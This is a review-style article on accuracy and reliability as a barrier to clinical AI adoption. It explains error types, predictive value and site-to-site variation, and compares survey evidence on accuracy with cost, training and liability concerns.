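# Accuracy and reliability concerns as a barrier to clinical AI adoption among health professionals

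## What accuracy and reliability mean for a clinical tool

Clinical AI is software built on machine learning (programs that learn patterns from examples) that health professionals use in patient care, for anything from note-writing to diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US doctors reported at least one such tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. Yet when researchers ask doctors, nurses and other health professionals what holds them back from using it, many name accuracy and reliability, which rank ahead of cost and job loss in a number of surveys. A barrier here means a reason that respondents give for not using AI, or for using it less, which may not be what actually prevents use.

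A clinical tool's accuracy is how often its output is correct, judged against a stated reference standard. Its reliability is whether it stays accurate when questions are repeated and across patient groups, hospitals and time.

### The main kinds of clinical AI

Most of the newer tools use a large language model, an AI system trained on text that produces written answers. The most common use among doctors in the American Medical Association survey was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%). Many products that do this search medical articles and guidelines, then write an answer based on the results. The best known in the United States, OpenEvidence, had 703,265 monthly users by June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of their questions concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and many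 fell outside the user's own specialty. For these tools, a mistake is a wrong or incomplete answer, such as a dose from a guideline for a different group of patients, and a user working outside their specialty may not know enough to notice it.

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Some of its errors are absurd. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe a scribe at their Amsterdam hospital that turned the heart drug nebivolol into a Dutch sentence meaning "patient reports no fun". It also added advice to continue chemotherapy when a patient had only mentioned a history of cancer. Other errors look ordinary. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors found one draft that wrongly recorded diabetes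 and another that wrongly recorded starting aspirin for ankle pain.

Decision support gives clinicians advice on diagnosis, tests or treatment, but they make the decision. It can give bad advice or omit advice they need, and a single answer can do both. Only 17% of the American doctors used AI to assist diagnosis.

Image-reading software marks suspected disease on scans and makes up most regulated AI devices. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Lee and Youn (2026) in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. The software can miss a finding or mark one that is not there, and a single average does not show which findings it misses. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of brain bleeds in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications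 of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* and found that research algorithms caught 91% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 75% of epidural bleeds, which lie just under the skull.

Risk prediction tools use data from the patient's record. Every 15 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital-software company Epic Systems, recalculates a score for the patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It triggers an alert when the score passes a cut-off. The model is wrong when it alerts for a patient who never develops sepsis or fails to alert for one who does.

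### Hallucination and omission

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in its sources, but studies differ in what they count. Taylor and colleagues used the word only for things nobody had discussed in the visit. They separately counted real information that the scribe had put in the wrong place, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. *Beyond human ears*, a review of scribe risks, attributes part of the variation in published hallucination rates to some studies counting only factual inaccuracies while others also count omissions. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same definition.

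An error of omission is leaving out something the patient needs, such as a test or a warning. One of the Davis notes lacked the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and the doctor rated the danger at four out of five. In *First, do NOHARM*, a safety test of AI advice on specialist consultations, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) distinguish omissions from errors of commission, which are harmful recommendations. In their simplified example, a good plan for an uncomplicated urinary infection includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Prescribing opioids would be an error of commission, and failing to mention the urine test would be an error of omission. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in their test. They are also hard to catch because there is no false sentence for a clinician to check against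 the chart.

### Accuracy, and why one figure is not enough

For tools that classify patients as having a disease or not, accuracy is more useful when split into separate measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It matters most to a clinician looking at an alert, who does not yet know which patients are ill.

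Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If two hospitals each gave 1,000 patients a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result would be more likely to be correct at the hospital where the disease was more common.

| | Hospital A: 20% have the disease | Hospital B: 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Correct alarms (90% of them) | 180 | 9 |
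| Patients without the disease | 800 | 990 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 80 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260, about 69% | 9 of 108, about 8% |

With *p* for the share of patients who have the disease, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

The same test has an overall accuracy of 90% in both hospitals, but clinicians in Hospital A learn that an alarm usually means disease, while in Hospital B eleven in twelve alarms are false. A clinician in Hospital B who calls the tool inaccurate is describing that experience correctly. Overall accuracy can be even more misleading than this, because software that never flagged anyone in Hospital B would be right 99% of the time.

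Positive predictive value also drops in real tools when the problem is less common. *AETHER* describes a smartphone video system that monitors surgically transplanted tissue for loss of blood supply. The system's positive predictive value was 71% in a study group where 24% of cases had the problem, but was projected to fall to about 29% at a more realistic rate of 5%.

The sensitivity and specificity of a clinical AI tool can vary between hospitals, although the worked example holds them fixed, as textbooks usually do, and *Advances in Point-of-Care Infectious Disease Diagnostics* describes them as "intrinsic properties of a test". *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the second version of the Epic model through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model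 on its own past patients, and the researchers chose a cut-off at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The cut-off was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another. Positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, and differences in prevalence do not explain the pattern. Among the encounters analysed, sepsis was more than twice as common at the University of Michigan (4.1%) as at MetroHealth in Cleveland (1.8%), which should have made Michigan's alerts correct more often. Instead, they were correct 13% of the time, compared with 20% at MetroHealth, because specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Because both prevalence and specificity can differ between hospitals, one hospital's published figures may not apply at another.

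Accuracy also depends on what counts as correct. For brain scans, the reference standard is usually a radiologist's reading. For sepsis it was a formal clinical definition, and for the Davis scribe it was the opinion of the doctor who had been in the room. Treatment advice is harder to score. Wu and colleagues had three physicians independently rate each of 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale, then scored the AI tools on precision, or positive predictive value (the share of recommended actions that the experts thought appropriate), and recall, or sensitivity (the share of needed actions that the tool included). Some decisions have no agreed answer, so accuracy in the strict sense can't be measured for them.

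### What reliability adds

Suppose two tools are each right 90% of the time, but one fails on every child's scan and nowhere else, while the other fails at random. Staff can avoid the first tool's errors by not using it on children's scans, but they have no comparable way to avoid the second's. Average accuracy doesn't reflect this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI systems in general in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models on two sets of non-medical tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

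At its simplest, reliability means giving the same answer to the same question. Language models draw each word from a range of probable ones, so identical questions can produce different replies. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, researchers gave models the same hospital case five times, and individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose grey-area decisions on which doctors also differ, so the figure is weak evidence of how models handle routine questions.

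A model can be consistent and still be wrong. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* compared four models, all since superseded, on treatment advice for 107 cases of liver, pancreas and bile-duct disease. Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent, changing its advice in 12.8% of repeats on average, and GPT-4o was the least, at 30.2%. But GPT-4o's first answers matched those of the hospital's specialist team more often, 72.9% of the time against 67.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues also separates consistency from accuracy. If a system succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, it scores (2*p* − 1)², so a system that always fails gets the same full marks as one that always succeeds.

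Clinicians also vary in how they word things. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their 100 cases, changing details that specialists had judged irrelevant to the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

A second part is stable performance across patient groups and sites. Hospitals differ in their scanners, laboratory methods, record systems and referral patterns, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats the resulting loss of performance as expected. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension* reports that one AI tool for reading heart tracings rose from 81.0% to 93.9% sensitivity on outside patients but fell from 79.6% to 58.7% specificity. It caught more disease in these patients but wrongly flagged about twice the share of people without it. Whether this is an improvement depends on the consequences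 of a false alarm.

A tool's accuracy can also change over time as patients, treatments and the software change. Even an update that improves a tool makes earlier tests of it out of date. Epic's second sepsis model uses a different type of algorithm from the first, and Wong and colleagues found that it performed better at all four sites. As of August 2025, however, more than 100 health care organisations were still running the original, so a published result for "the Epic Sepsis Model" may describe a version that a given hospital does not have.

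### Where a barrier can sit

An individual clinician decides whether to open a tool and whether to act on its output, which involves judging whether an alert is right and whether there is time to check it. The organisation that buys the tool decides for thousands of patients at once. It can validate the tool locally by testing it on its own patients before or during use. Wong and colleagues recommend this and note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without it. An organisation can also refuse outright. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* that some hospital technology chiefs, including the one at Mass General Brigham in Boston, still rule out certain uses, so a clinician there may fully trust a tool but be unable to use it.

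Governments decide which tools need approval and on what evidence. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, but apparently none built on generative AI, which includes large language models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). US law exempts administrative software. It also exempts decision support that meets certain conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. An American doctor who consults a chatbot about treatment is therefore using a tool the FDA has not authorised as a medical device, and the doctor or the employer must judge its accuracy. Updates are another problem, because the FDA's system evaluates a device at one point in time. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a plan for future changes, so they don't need a new application for each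 change the plan covers.

There are four competing explanations of what holds health professionals back from using AI. The most direct, which takes survey answers at face value, is that clinicians hesitate because the tools make mistakes. The second is that cost and lack of training are the main obstacles, and accuracy is a concern for people who already have access. The third is that clinicians fear errors chiefly because they may be held legally responsible for them. The fourth, based on the growth in use, is that even sincere doubts about accuracy do not stop people from using the tools. If accuracy is the obstacle, better tools should raise use by themselves. If cost and training are the obstacles, even a flawless tool would go unused in a clinic that could not afford it. If liability is the obstacle, a change in the law might do more than a better model. If doubts do not stop use at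 all, what matters is how carefully clinicians check the tools they already use.

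## The view that accuracy is the main barrier

Many different kinds of clinicians tell researchers that accuracy is their main concern about AI, which is the best evidence that mistakes are the main barrier to adoption.

### The survey results

Doximity, an online network for US medical professionals, surveyed 3,151 of its physician members in two waves, in March and April 2025 and from November 2025 to January 2026. It asked them to select all of their greatest "barriers or concerns" in using AI in their practice. Accuracy and reliability came first, at 71%. According to TechTarget's *Survey*, a news article on the results, legal and regulatory uncertainty came second at 48% and ethical considerations third at 42%, so no other concern, including cost and job loss, can have drawn more than 42%.

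Accuracy was also the top concern in every age group and in all 15 specialties, and paediatricians named it most often (78%). This consistency matters more than the overall 71%, because the specialties differ widely in their work and in their use of AI, which ranged from 46% among dermatologists to 64% among neurologists. A concern that came from one bad product, or from older doctors' unease with computers, would probably have varied more between groups.

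Doximity recruited only its own members and cautions that the results may not hold for physicians in general. The wording is a bigger problem because one question covers both barriers and concerns, so even doctors who use AI every day could choose accuracy. Since 54% of respondents used AI and 71% named accuracy, at least 25% did both. Concerns about accuracy did not keep these doctors from using AI, and the survey does not show whether they would use it more without those concerns.

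Epocrates, which makes a medical reference app, found a similar result in its *Survey* (2026) of 519 clinicians. Three in four named accuracy as a concern, and 45% named liability and regulatory uncertainty. Lack of trust was more common among people who used AI (89%) than in the whole sample (82%), which is evidence against the idea that clinicians doubt AI because they are unfamiliar with it. Users complained about hallucinations, inconsistent performance and errors in documentation, which are problems that people tend to learn about by using the tools.

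A much smaller survey allows a direct comparison with cost. *Artificial Intelligence Competencies and Educational Needs Among ERNICA Members* (Till, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a European network of specialists in rare birth defects, mainly of the gut, diaphragm and abdominal wall. Reliability and accuracy was a main concern for 80% of respondents, ethical issues for 71%, loss of surgical skills for 38%, patients' acceptance for 27%, and cost and resource allocation for 25%.

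Only 89 of the network's 389 members replied, though, and they are an unusual group. Just over half were paediatric surgeons, 80 worked in academic medical centres, and four were patient representatives. The clinicians treat conditions so rare that developers have few cases to train a tool on, so they have better reason than most to doubt its accuracy. People who work for a teaching hospital also seldom pay for its software. Most respondents were only mildly worried. When Till and colleagues asked how they felt about barriers to adopting AI, 69% had "some concerns" and 15% had "significant concerns".

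For *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care*, Vimalananda, Kragen and Leibowitz (2026) surveyed primary care clinicians in the Veterans Health Administration, the public health system for US military veterans. The clinicians rated each possible concern separately in October 2025. Of the 170 who replied (17% of those contacted), 68.8% were moderately or very apprehensive about the accuracy of outputs, compared with 38.8% for job security. Slightly more were apprehensive about accountability and liability (72.4%, a difference of only six people), and transparency about how AI reached a decision was close behind accuracy at 66.5%. The survey supports the claim that accuracy worries clinicians more than job loss does, but not the claim that it stands well above every other concern.

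Pruski, Woolley and Withers (2025), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, surveyed people in Wales online from December 2024 to March 2025. The respondents included 130 health professionals who take part in treatment decisions. These professionals read about a hypothetical tool that learns from patients' own reports of their health, then ranked five barriers. They ranked lack of reassurance about the AI's performance in their own patient group first, followed by lack of input into its development from the people affected. Loss of freedom in decision-making came third, ahead of colleagues' negative attitudes and distraction from patients' needs.

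The top answer is more specific than "accuracy". A clinician who gives it may accept that a tool works on average but still want to know whether it works on their patients. Local validation might settle that doubt, but a better model would not.

The eight professionals who opposed AI in health care instead ranked loss of decision-making freedom first, an objection that greater accuracy would do little to address. Eight people are too few to show how common this objection is, and opponents may have been less likely to take part, since 72% of the professionals supported AI. Almost two-thirds of all the professionals also worked in the Cardiff area, where the researchers are based.

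The Welsh ranking covered five barriers but not cost or job loss, so it can't show that accuracy matters more than either. The free-text answers are a better test because respondents could raise any concern. None of the 309 participants, 179 of whom were members of the public, gave cost as their main concern. The most common main concern was unintended or negative consequences, a category broad enough to include errors and many other problems.

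Pruski and colleagues also asked the professionals to rank five things that would help adoption. National guidance on using AI, including on legal liability, came first, and evidence of effectiveness came second. Even clinicians who doubt a tool's performance may therefore look to the state for an answer before the developer.

Earlier research had similar findings. Before writing their questions, Pruski and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, 67 of which covered staff, and found that performance was the most prominent theme among them. They counted practical usefulness as part of performance, so the theme also covers tools that were accurate but not very useful. *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 interview and group-discussion studies involving 238 clinicians. Fear of errors was a recurring theme,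 along with privacy, legal liability and bias.

Henzler, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care*, also collected the factors that make professionals more willing to use AI, covering 72 studies with 15,325 participants. The most common factor, listed in 23 studies, was improved sensitivity and specificity or fewer missed diagnoses. Only two studies listed having no fear of job loss. But 62 of the 72 studies asked about hypothetical tools or scenarios, so the review covers clinicians' expectations of AI more than their experience of using it. In addition, 20 of the studies were in radiology, where sensitivity and specificity are everyday terms.

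### Why accuracy would outrank cost and job loss

Clinicians may worry more about errors than about cost or job losses because they answer for the notes and prescriptions they sign. The hospital usually pays for the tool, and staff shortages make redundancy seem remote. If this explanation is right, clinicians would describe errors as their own problem and cost as someone else's.

For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, researchers at Karlstad University in Sweden interviewed 18 cancer-care professionals and a specialist in medical AI development. A small number thought it unclear who should be responsible for an AI tool's mistake, but several insisted that the clinician should be. One said that if a patient's scan goes out with a wrong interpretation, the error is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI". Doctors interviewed for *Physicians' perspectives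 on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* expressed a similar view of software that reads heart tracings. One compared its output to a laboratory result, which a physician has to verify.

Some clinicians accept this responsibility and still think it unfair. A doctor quoted in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, said "I'm the one signing the treatment orders" and asked how much of the blame for wrong advice belonged to the developers. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of the junior doctors would hold the clinician solely responsible if a patient came to harm where AI was in use, a further 48% would have the clinician share responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both, and none would hold the developer solely responsible.

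Much of this concerns legal responsibility, which may be a separate barrier, but the argument from accuracy does not depend on the law. Even a doctor who is not liable for an AI tool's error has to face the patient, correct the treatment and explain the mistake to colleagues. A more accurate tool makes this happen less often.

There is less evidence that clinicians overlook cost because somebody else pays. The cancer-care professionals thought that AI tools could be expensive but expected the benefits to make up for it. They gave cost more weight when they described how organisations choose tools. One Swedish region had five criteria for buying a tool: a good use case, quality, economic viability, technical integration and whether it could be validated locally. The framing of a question may also affect how much weight clinicians give to cost, since doctors and nurses in Wolters Kluwer's *Defining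 AI's role in the care setting remains a key challenge* put the cost of implementation first when asked about barriers in their organisation.

Clinicians who pay for their own software provide a stricter test. Many German general practitioners own their practices, and *Artificial intelligence in general practice in Germany* reports how 154 people in general practice rated a list of barriers. About 43% agreed that they had concerns about reliability, and about 38% that they had concerns about finances or billing. That gap is five percentage points, compared with 55 in the survey by Till and colleagues. The difference is consistent with the idea that people care about a tool's price when they pay for it, although the questions were asked differently in the two surveys. The German result also weakens the view that accuracy is the main barrier, because more respondents (55%) said they did not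 know of any suitable AI application, and concerns about data security and the law were as common as concerns about reliability.

Job loss to AI seems remote to most American doctors. In a report on physicians' pay, Doximity (2026) found that 78% thought AI had increased their sense of job security or left it unchanged, and 85% said the shortage of physicians had affected their practice. The shortage may explain the sense of security, but the figures don't show that it does. The cancer-care interviews come closer to showing a link. One participant said that Sweden lacks radiation oncologists and that AI had let the department get back on schedule, so the tool was doing work the department didn't have enough staff to do. The interviewees generally thought clinical jobs were safe for several years and administrative jobs less so. One disagreed about the long run, saying that "we may be working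 ourselves out".

The staff-shortage explanation does not fit well with evidence from Cameroon. *Healthcare providers' perception and knowledge of the use of artificial intelligence* surveyed 494 health care providers in two districts there, and 308 of them (62%) named job displacement as a challenge, more than named anything else. Accuracy was not on the list of options, so we can't tell whether it would have ranked higher. But Cameroon has far fewer doctors per head than the United States, and the shortage evidently did not make these providers feel that their jobs were safe.

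### How errors use up the time a tool saves

Accuracy can also decide whether a tool is worth using when it costs the clinician nothing. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a free tool drafts a document and saves 4 minutes of work each time. Checking the draft takes 3 minutes, and each error costs 30 minutes to put right. The average gain per use is:

minutes gained = 4 − 3 − (error rate × 30)

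The clinician gains 0.7 minutes per use at an error rate of 1% but loses 0.5 minutes at 5%. The tool breaks even at one error in 30 uses, or about 3.3%.

| Hypothetical tool | Minutes saved | Minutes checking | Average minutes lost to errors | Net gain per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of drafts contain an error | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1% of drafts contain an error | 4 | 3 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| No errors, but the clinician still checks | 4 | 3 | 0 | +1.0 |
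| 5% contain an error, all within a fifth of drafts that the tool marks as doubtful | 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | +1.9 |

Someone who used the tool 20 times a day would lose 10 minutes a day at the 5% error rate and gain 14 minutes at the 1% rate. This calculation does not depend on price, so at the higher error rate, hospital staff would still be right to ignore the tool even if it were free.

In this example, even a flawless tool gains only one minute per use if the clinician can't tell that it is flawless and keeps checking. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time gains more if it reliably marks the drafts that might be wrong, because the clinician can then skip checking the others. Sam Ashoo, an emergency physician quoted by epocrates, complained that current tools never indicate when an answer is only half certain.

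Interviews suggest that many clinicians expect to check everything AI produces. After trying AI-written ward notes in a simulation for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, one junior doctor said, "You need to go back and review everything before it can be used." Mindy Lee, a children's hormone specialist at Stanford quoted by epocrates, reviews everything her AI scribe writes, as she would a trainee's notes.

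The time needed to check AI output varies greatly from tool to tool. Some of the cancer-care professionals used software that outlines organs on scans before radiotherapy. A specialist can see at a glance that an outline is wrong and redraw it, and one participant described physicians who no longer had to spend three hours on a patient. Because the software saves so much time and its errors are easy to correct, it can make quite a few mistakes and still be worth using. The clinicians in the epocrates survey could check an answer about one guideline fairly easily, but had much more trouble checking a summary of a large body of evidence, especially outside their own field. One doctor worried that AI that reads heart tracings would add work even when its output was correct, because each extra finding needs assessment.

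The harm from an error varies even more. Thirty minutes might be a fair estimate for a wrong entry in a note, but it is far too low for a missed cancer. If an error did ten times as much damage, the break-even point would fall from one error in 30 uses to one in 300. Clinicians should therefore trust the same technology less as the stakes rise, and there is some evidence that they do. *Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about large language models, conducted in 2024 and 2025 among 2,235 staff at two large US health systems. Accuracy or reliability was among the main concerns. About 71% trusted human experts more than AI to give a diagnosis, but 54% trusted AI at least as much as human experts to design a diet and exercise programme. This comparison is suggestive at best, because only 14% of those who gave their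 job were physicians, and some people may think less of diet experts than of diagnosticians.

Even professionals find it hard to decide which errors are worse. When Pruski and colleagues asked whether it would be worse for an AI to mistakenly recommend a treatment or to mistakenly fail to recommend one, most respondents said they did not know. This gives little guidance to developers who can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

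AI seems to save many of its current users more time than they spend checking it. Three-quarters of the AI users in the Doximity survey said that it had reduced their administrative burden. However, they were judging their own workload, and the figure excludes doctors who had tried a tool and given up on it. The calculation also assumes that clinicians check the output. Skipping the check saves three minutes each time but lets errors through to the patient.

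### Cases where clinicians rejected a tool

Survey answers and worked examples can show that accuracy ought to matter, but the strongest evidence would be tools that clinicians stopped using because of errors. The cancer-care interviews include a few such cases. One hospital validated a commercial product before buying it, then found that it produced too many false positives in practice. Another participant had tested AI models for pathology, the study of tissue samples, and said they behaved "in a crazy way" on slides from other groups of patients. Some participants were considering replacing their current tools because of unacceptable error rates, high costs and missing features. Others had seen sceptical colleagues change their minds once the results were good. These accounts fit the prediction that clinicians would use AI tools more if the tools were more accurate.

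Better tools may take a while to have that effect. Ashoo said that doctors who tried early chatbots ran into invented facts and fake links, and that their bad first impression "is very difficult to overcome". A doctor who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 has little reason to check whether newer versions are better, so some of the doubt doctors express in surveys may be about products that no longer exist.

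Some of the resistance described in the same interviews had little to do with errors. Participants described colleagues who turned down an algorithm's help even when it worked, because they wanted the right answer to come from their own knowledge. Radiologists at one hospital resisted a tool that other institutions had already accepted, because nobody had told them about it early in the adoption process.

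## The view that cost and training matter more, and why surveys disagree

In several surveys, money, equipment or training ranked ahead of accuracy as a barrier to adopting AI. On this view, many clinicians never get the chance to doubt a tool's answers, because nobody has bought the tool for them or taught them to use it. In other surveys, accuracy came first. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the questions researchers asked, the answers they offered and the people they reached.

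### Surveys with a different order

The clearest result for cost comes from the United States. For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March 2026 about barriers to AI adoption in their organisation. Cost of implementation came first (55%), followed by concerns about quality and reliability (47%) and a lack of trustworthy source data (43%). Wolters Kluwer published only these three results, so we can't tell how far behind training or job loss came, or whether respondents could choose them.

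Lack of infrastructure was the leading barrier in a larger international survey of 1,049 physicians in 50 countries and territories. Bold, Serin and colleagues conducted it between June and September 2024 and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. OwnYourAI's *Global Physician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a vendor's summary of the paper, puts lack of infrastructure and resources at 62%, limited access to data and computing power at 58.8%, and data privacy and security at 48%. Lack of trust ranked lower. Only 27.8% of the physicians had practical experience with AI tools, and 17.7% had any formal training in AI.

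Bold and colleagues also looked at which physicians used AI. Physicians whose institutions had bought AI tools were far more likely to use AI, and formal training was the other strong predictor. Believing that the available tools suited health care was a weaker predictor. This is the best evidence for the view that cost and training come first, because it concerns what physicians did rather than what they said held them back. Part of the link is almost true by definition, since nobody can use a hospital system that the hospital hasn't bought. For the rest, causation could run in either direction, because hospitals may buy tools where doctors already want them, and enthusiasts may be the ones who sign up for training.

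*Global Adoption, Promotion, Impact, and Deployment of AI in Patient Care* (Oleribe, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 506 health care leaders and providers worldwide in October and November 2024. Of the 402 who answered the question on barriers, the largest share, 30.1%, chose lack of knowledge of AI, while 15.9% chose fear of job loss and 9.7% chose staff resistance to change. Fewer chose the cost of acquiring AI or inadequate staff skills. Only 13.1% of respondents said that their organisation had adopted AI, so few had an AI tool at work whose accuracy they could judge.

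*Healthcare Providers' Perspectives on Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Adoption, Adaptation, Assimilation* (Oleribe, Brash and colleagues, 2026) reports a small American survey, run from December 2024 to February 2025, that had the same top two answers. Of 77 people, 19 chose knowledge of AI as the most important barrier, 13 chose fear of job loss and eight chose the cost of acquisition. The two surveys share a lead author and much of their questionnaire, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

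Vlad, Popazu and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, surveyed 205 people in Romania about AI in rheumatoid arthritis care. Respondents cited the lack of common data standards across medical systems (42%), lack of staff training (37%) and high costs (36%) more often than concerns about diagnostic accuracy (21%). This result is harder to reconcile with the view that accuracy is the main concern, because respondents could name accuracy and most did not. However, the sample combined rheumatologists, general practitioners and other specialists with patients, who don't buy the software or work with it.

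The Digital Medicine Society's *3 Key Insights for the 2026 Health AI Horizon* reports the largest of these surveys. The society and Google for Health questioned 2,041 people in 90 countries, 29% of them clinicians. The top barriers were fitting AI into the workflow (72%), unclear direction from leaders (68%) and limited staff capacity or training (61%).

Only the Wolters Kluwer respondents ranked cost as the top barrier. In the other surveys, the leading barriers were knowledge, training, infrastructure or workflow, and these don't all have the same remedy. A price cut would help a clinic that can't afford an AI scribe, but not a doctor who has a free chatbot and doesn't know what to use it for.

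### What a lack of knowledge can mean

Someone who chooses "knowledge of AI" as a barrier may never have come across a suitable tool. For example, *Artificial intelligence awareness, usage, and readiness among fellows* surveyed senior doctors of the West African College of Physicians. About 84% had at least some familiarity with AI in medicine, but nearly 65% knew of no AI tool made for medical education, which is part of their work.

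Orthopaedic doctors surveyed in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Orthopedic Practice* named lack of knowledge and training as their leading barrier, although only 5.4% had neither used AI tools nor become familiar with them. Another 22.9% had tested such tools but did not go on to use them regularly. Since most of these doctors knew that the tools existed, the knowledge they lacked was probably about how to use them well.

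A lack of training can also mean not knowing how to judge a tool's output. More than two-thirds of the Digital Medicine Society's respondents did not feel "very confident" using or evaluating AI, and critical evaluation was the weakest area in almost every role. A doctor who can't tell a good answer from a bad one could reasonably describe the problem as a lack of training or as a doubt about accuracy. The Digital Medicine Society treats clinicians' uncertainty about whether to trust an output as a training need and recommends courses on checking AI's answers, but another research team might have counted it as a concern about reliability.

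Training can teach clinicians when to check an answer, but it does not change the tool's error rate. *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Alati, Pigné and colleagues, 2026), a French survey of 1,625 health professionals and students, found that people with AI training were more confident about using AI for diagnosis and patient management. Only 90 respondents had received any training, and they may have been more confident before it. Their greater confidence would be a poor result if they were no better at spotting errors, which the survey did not test.

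### Asking about a person or an organisation

Wolters Kluwer asked about barriers in the respondent's organisation. Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine* (2026), in which accuracy came first, asked about "your practice". A doctor could truthfully answer the two questions differently, because usually the organisation pays for the AI and the doctor has to act on its output.

The Wolters Kluwer survey contains evidence of this difference. In answer to another question, 74% of the same doctors and nurses cited hallucinations as a major concern, compared with the 47% who named quality and reliability as a barrier for their organisation. At least 27% of the sample therefore worried about hallucinations without naming reliability as a barrier for their organisation. The two questions differ in more than whether they concern the individual or the organisation, but the same people answered both in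 the same week, so differences between samples can't explain the gap.

Only 9% of these doctors said they never used generative AI at work, so cost was not keeping most of them away from AI altogether. It is more likely to limit which tools their employers buy. Many clinicians get round this by using their own accounts. *Artificial Intelligence Use Among Health Care Professionals* (Sezgin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 524 professionals in the United States and Britain and found that 40.1% used AI tools for work through a personal account, compared with 24.4% who had tools built into their employer's systems. A personal chatbot account may cost nothing, but a scribe that writes into the patient's record needs a contract and technical work that only the organisation can arrange.

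Open-ended answers also depend on whether the question is about a person or an organisation. In *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*, 69 people described barriers to implementation in their own words. Their main themes included weak computer systems, gaps in regulation and liability, and a lack of training. One wrote, "There is no technical support team that understands AI systems." In Wales, Pruski and colleagues also collected free-text answers, but asked for people's main concern, and nobody named cost. People think about networks and budgets when asked about implementation, but about what might go wrong for a patient when asked about their concerns.

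Accuracy matters to organisations as well as clinicians, partly because hospitals bear the cost of correcting mistakes made by unreliable software. Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed American health systems as organisations. Sezgin and colleagues cite their survey as an example of research that emphasises the maturity of the tools alongside cost and regulatory uncertainty.

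### Selecting, rating and ranking

Whether a survey lets people choose one barrier or several can change which barrier ranks first, even if their opinions stay the same. Suppose all 100 clinicians at a hospital doubt a tool's accuracy. For 40 of them, the bigger obstacle is that their department can't afford it, and for another 30, it is a lack of training. The remaining 30 have no obstacle except accuracy. Accuracy ranks first, with 100 responses, if the clinicians can choose every barrier that applies, but cost ranks first, with 40, if they can choose only the biggest.

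| Question put to the 100 clinicians | Accuracy | Cost | Training | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select all the barriers that apply | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Select the main barrier | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Select the main barrier, with accuracy left off the list | – | 40 | 30 | 30 |

A select-all question measures how many people share a worry, and accuracy is often selected because almost anyone can have some doubt about a tool's output. A question about the main barrier measures how often that doubt outweighs every other concern. In this hospital, most clinicians are concerned about accuracy, but it is not the main obstacle for most of them.

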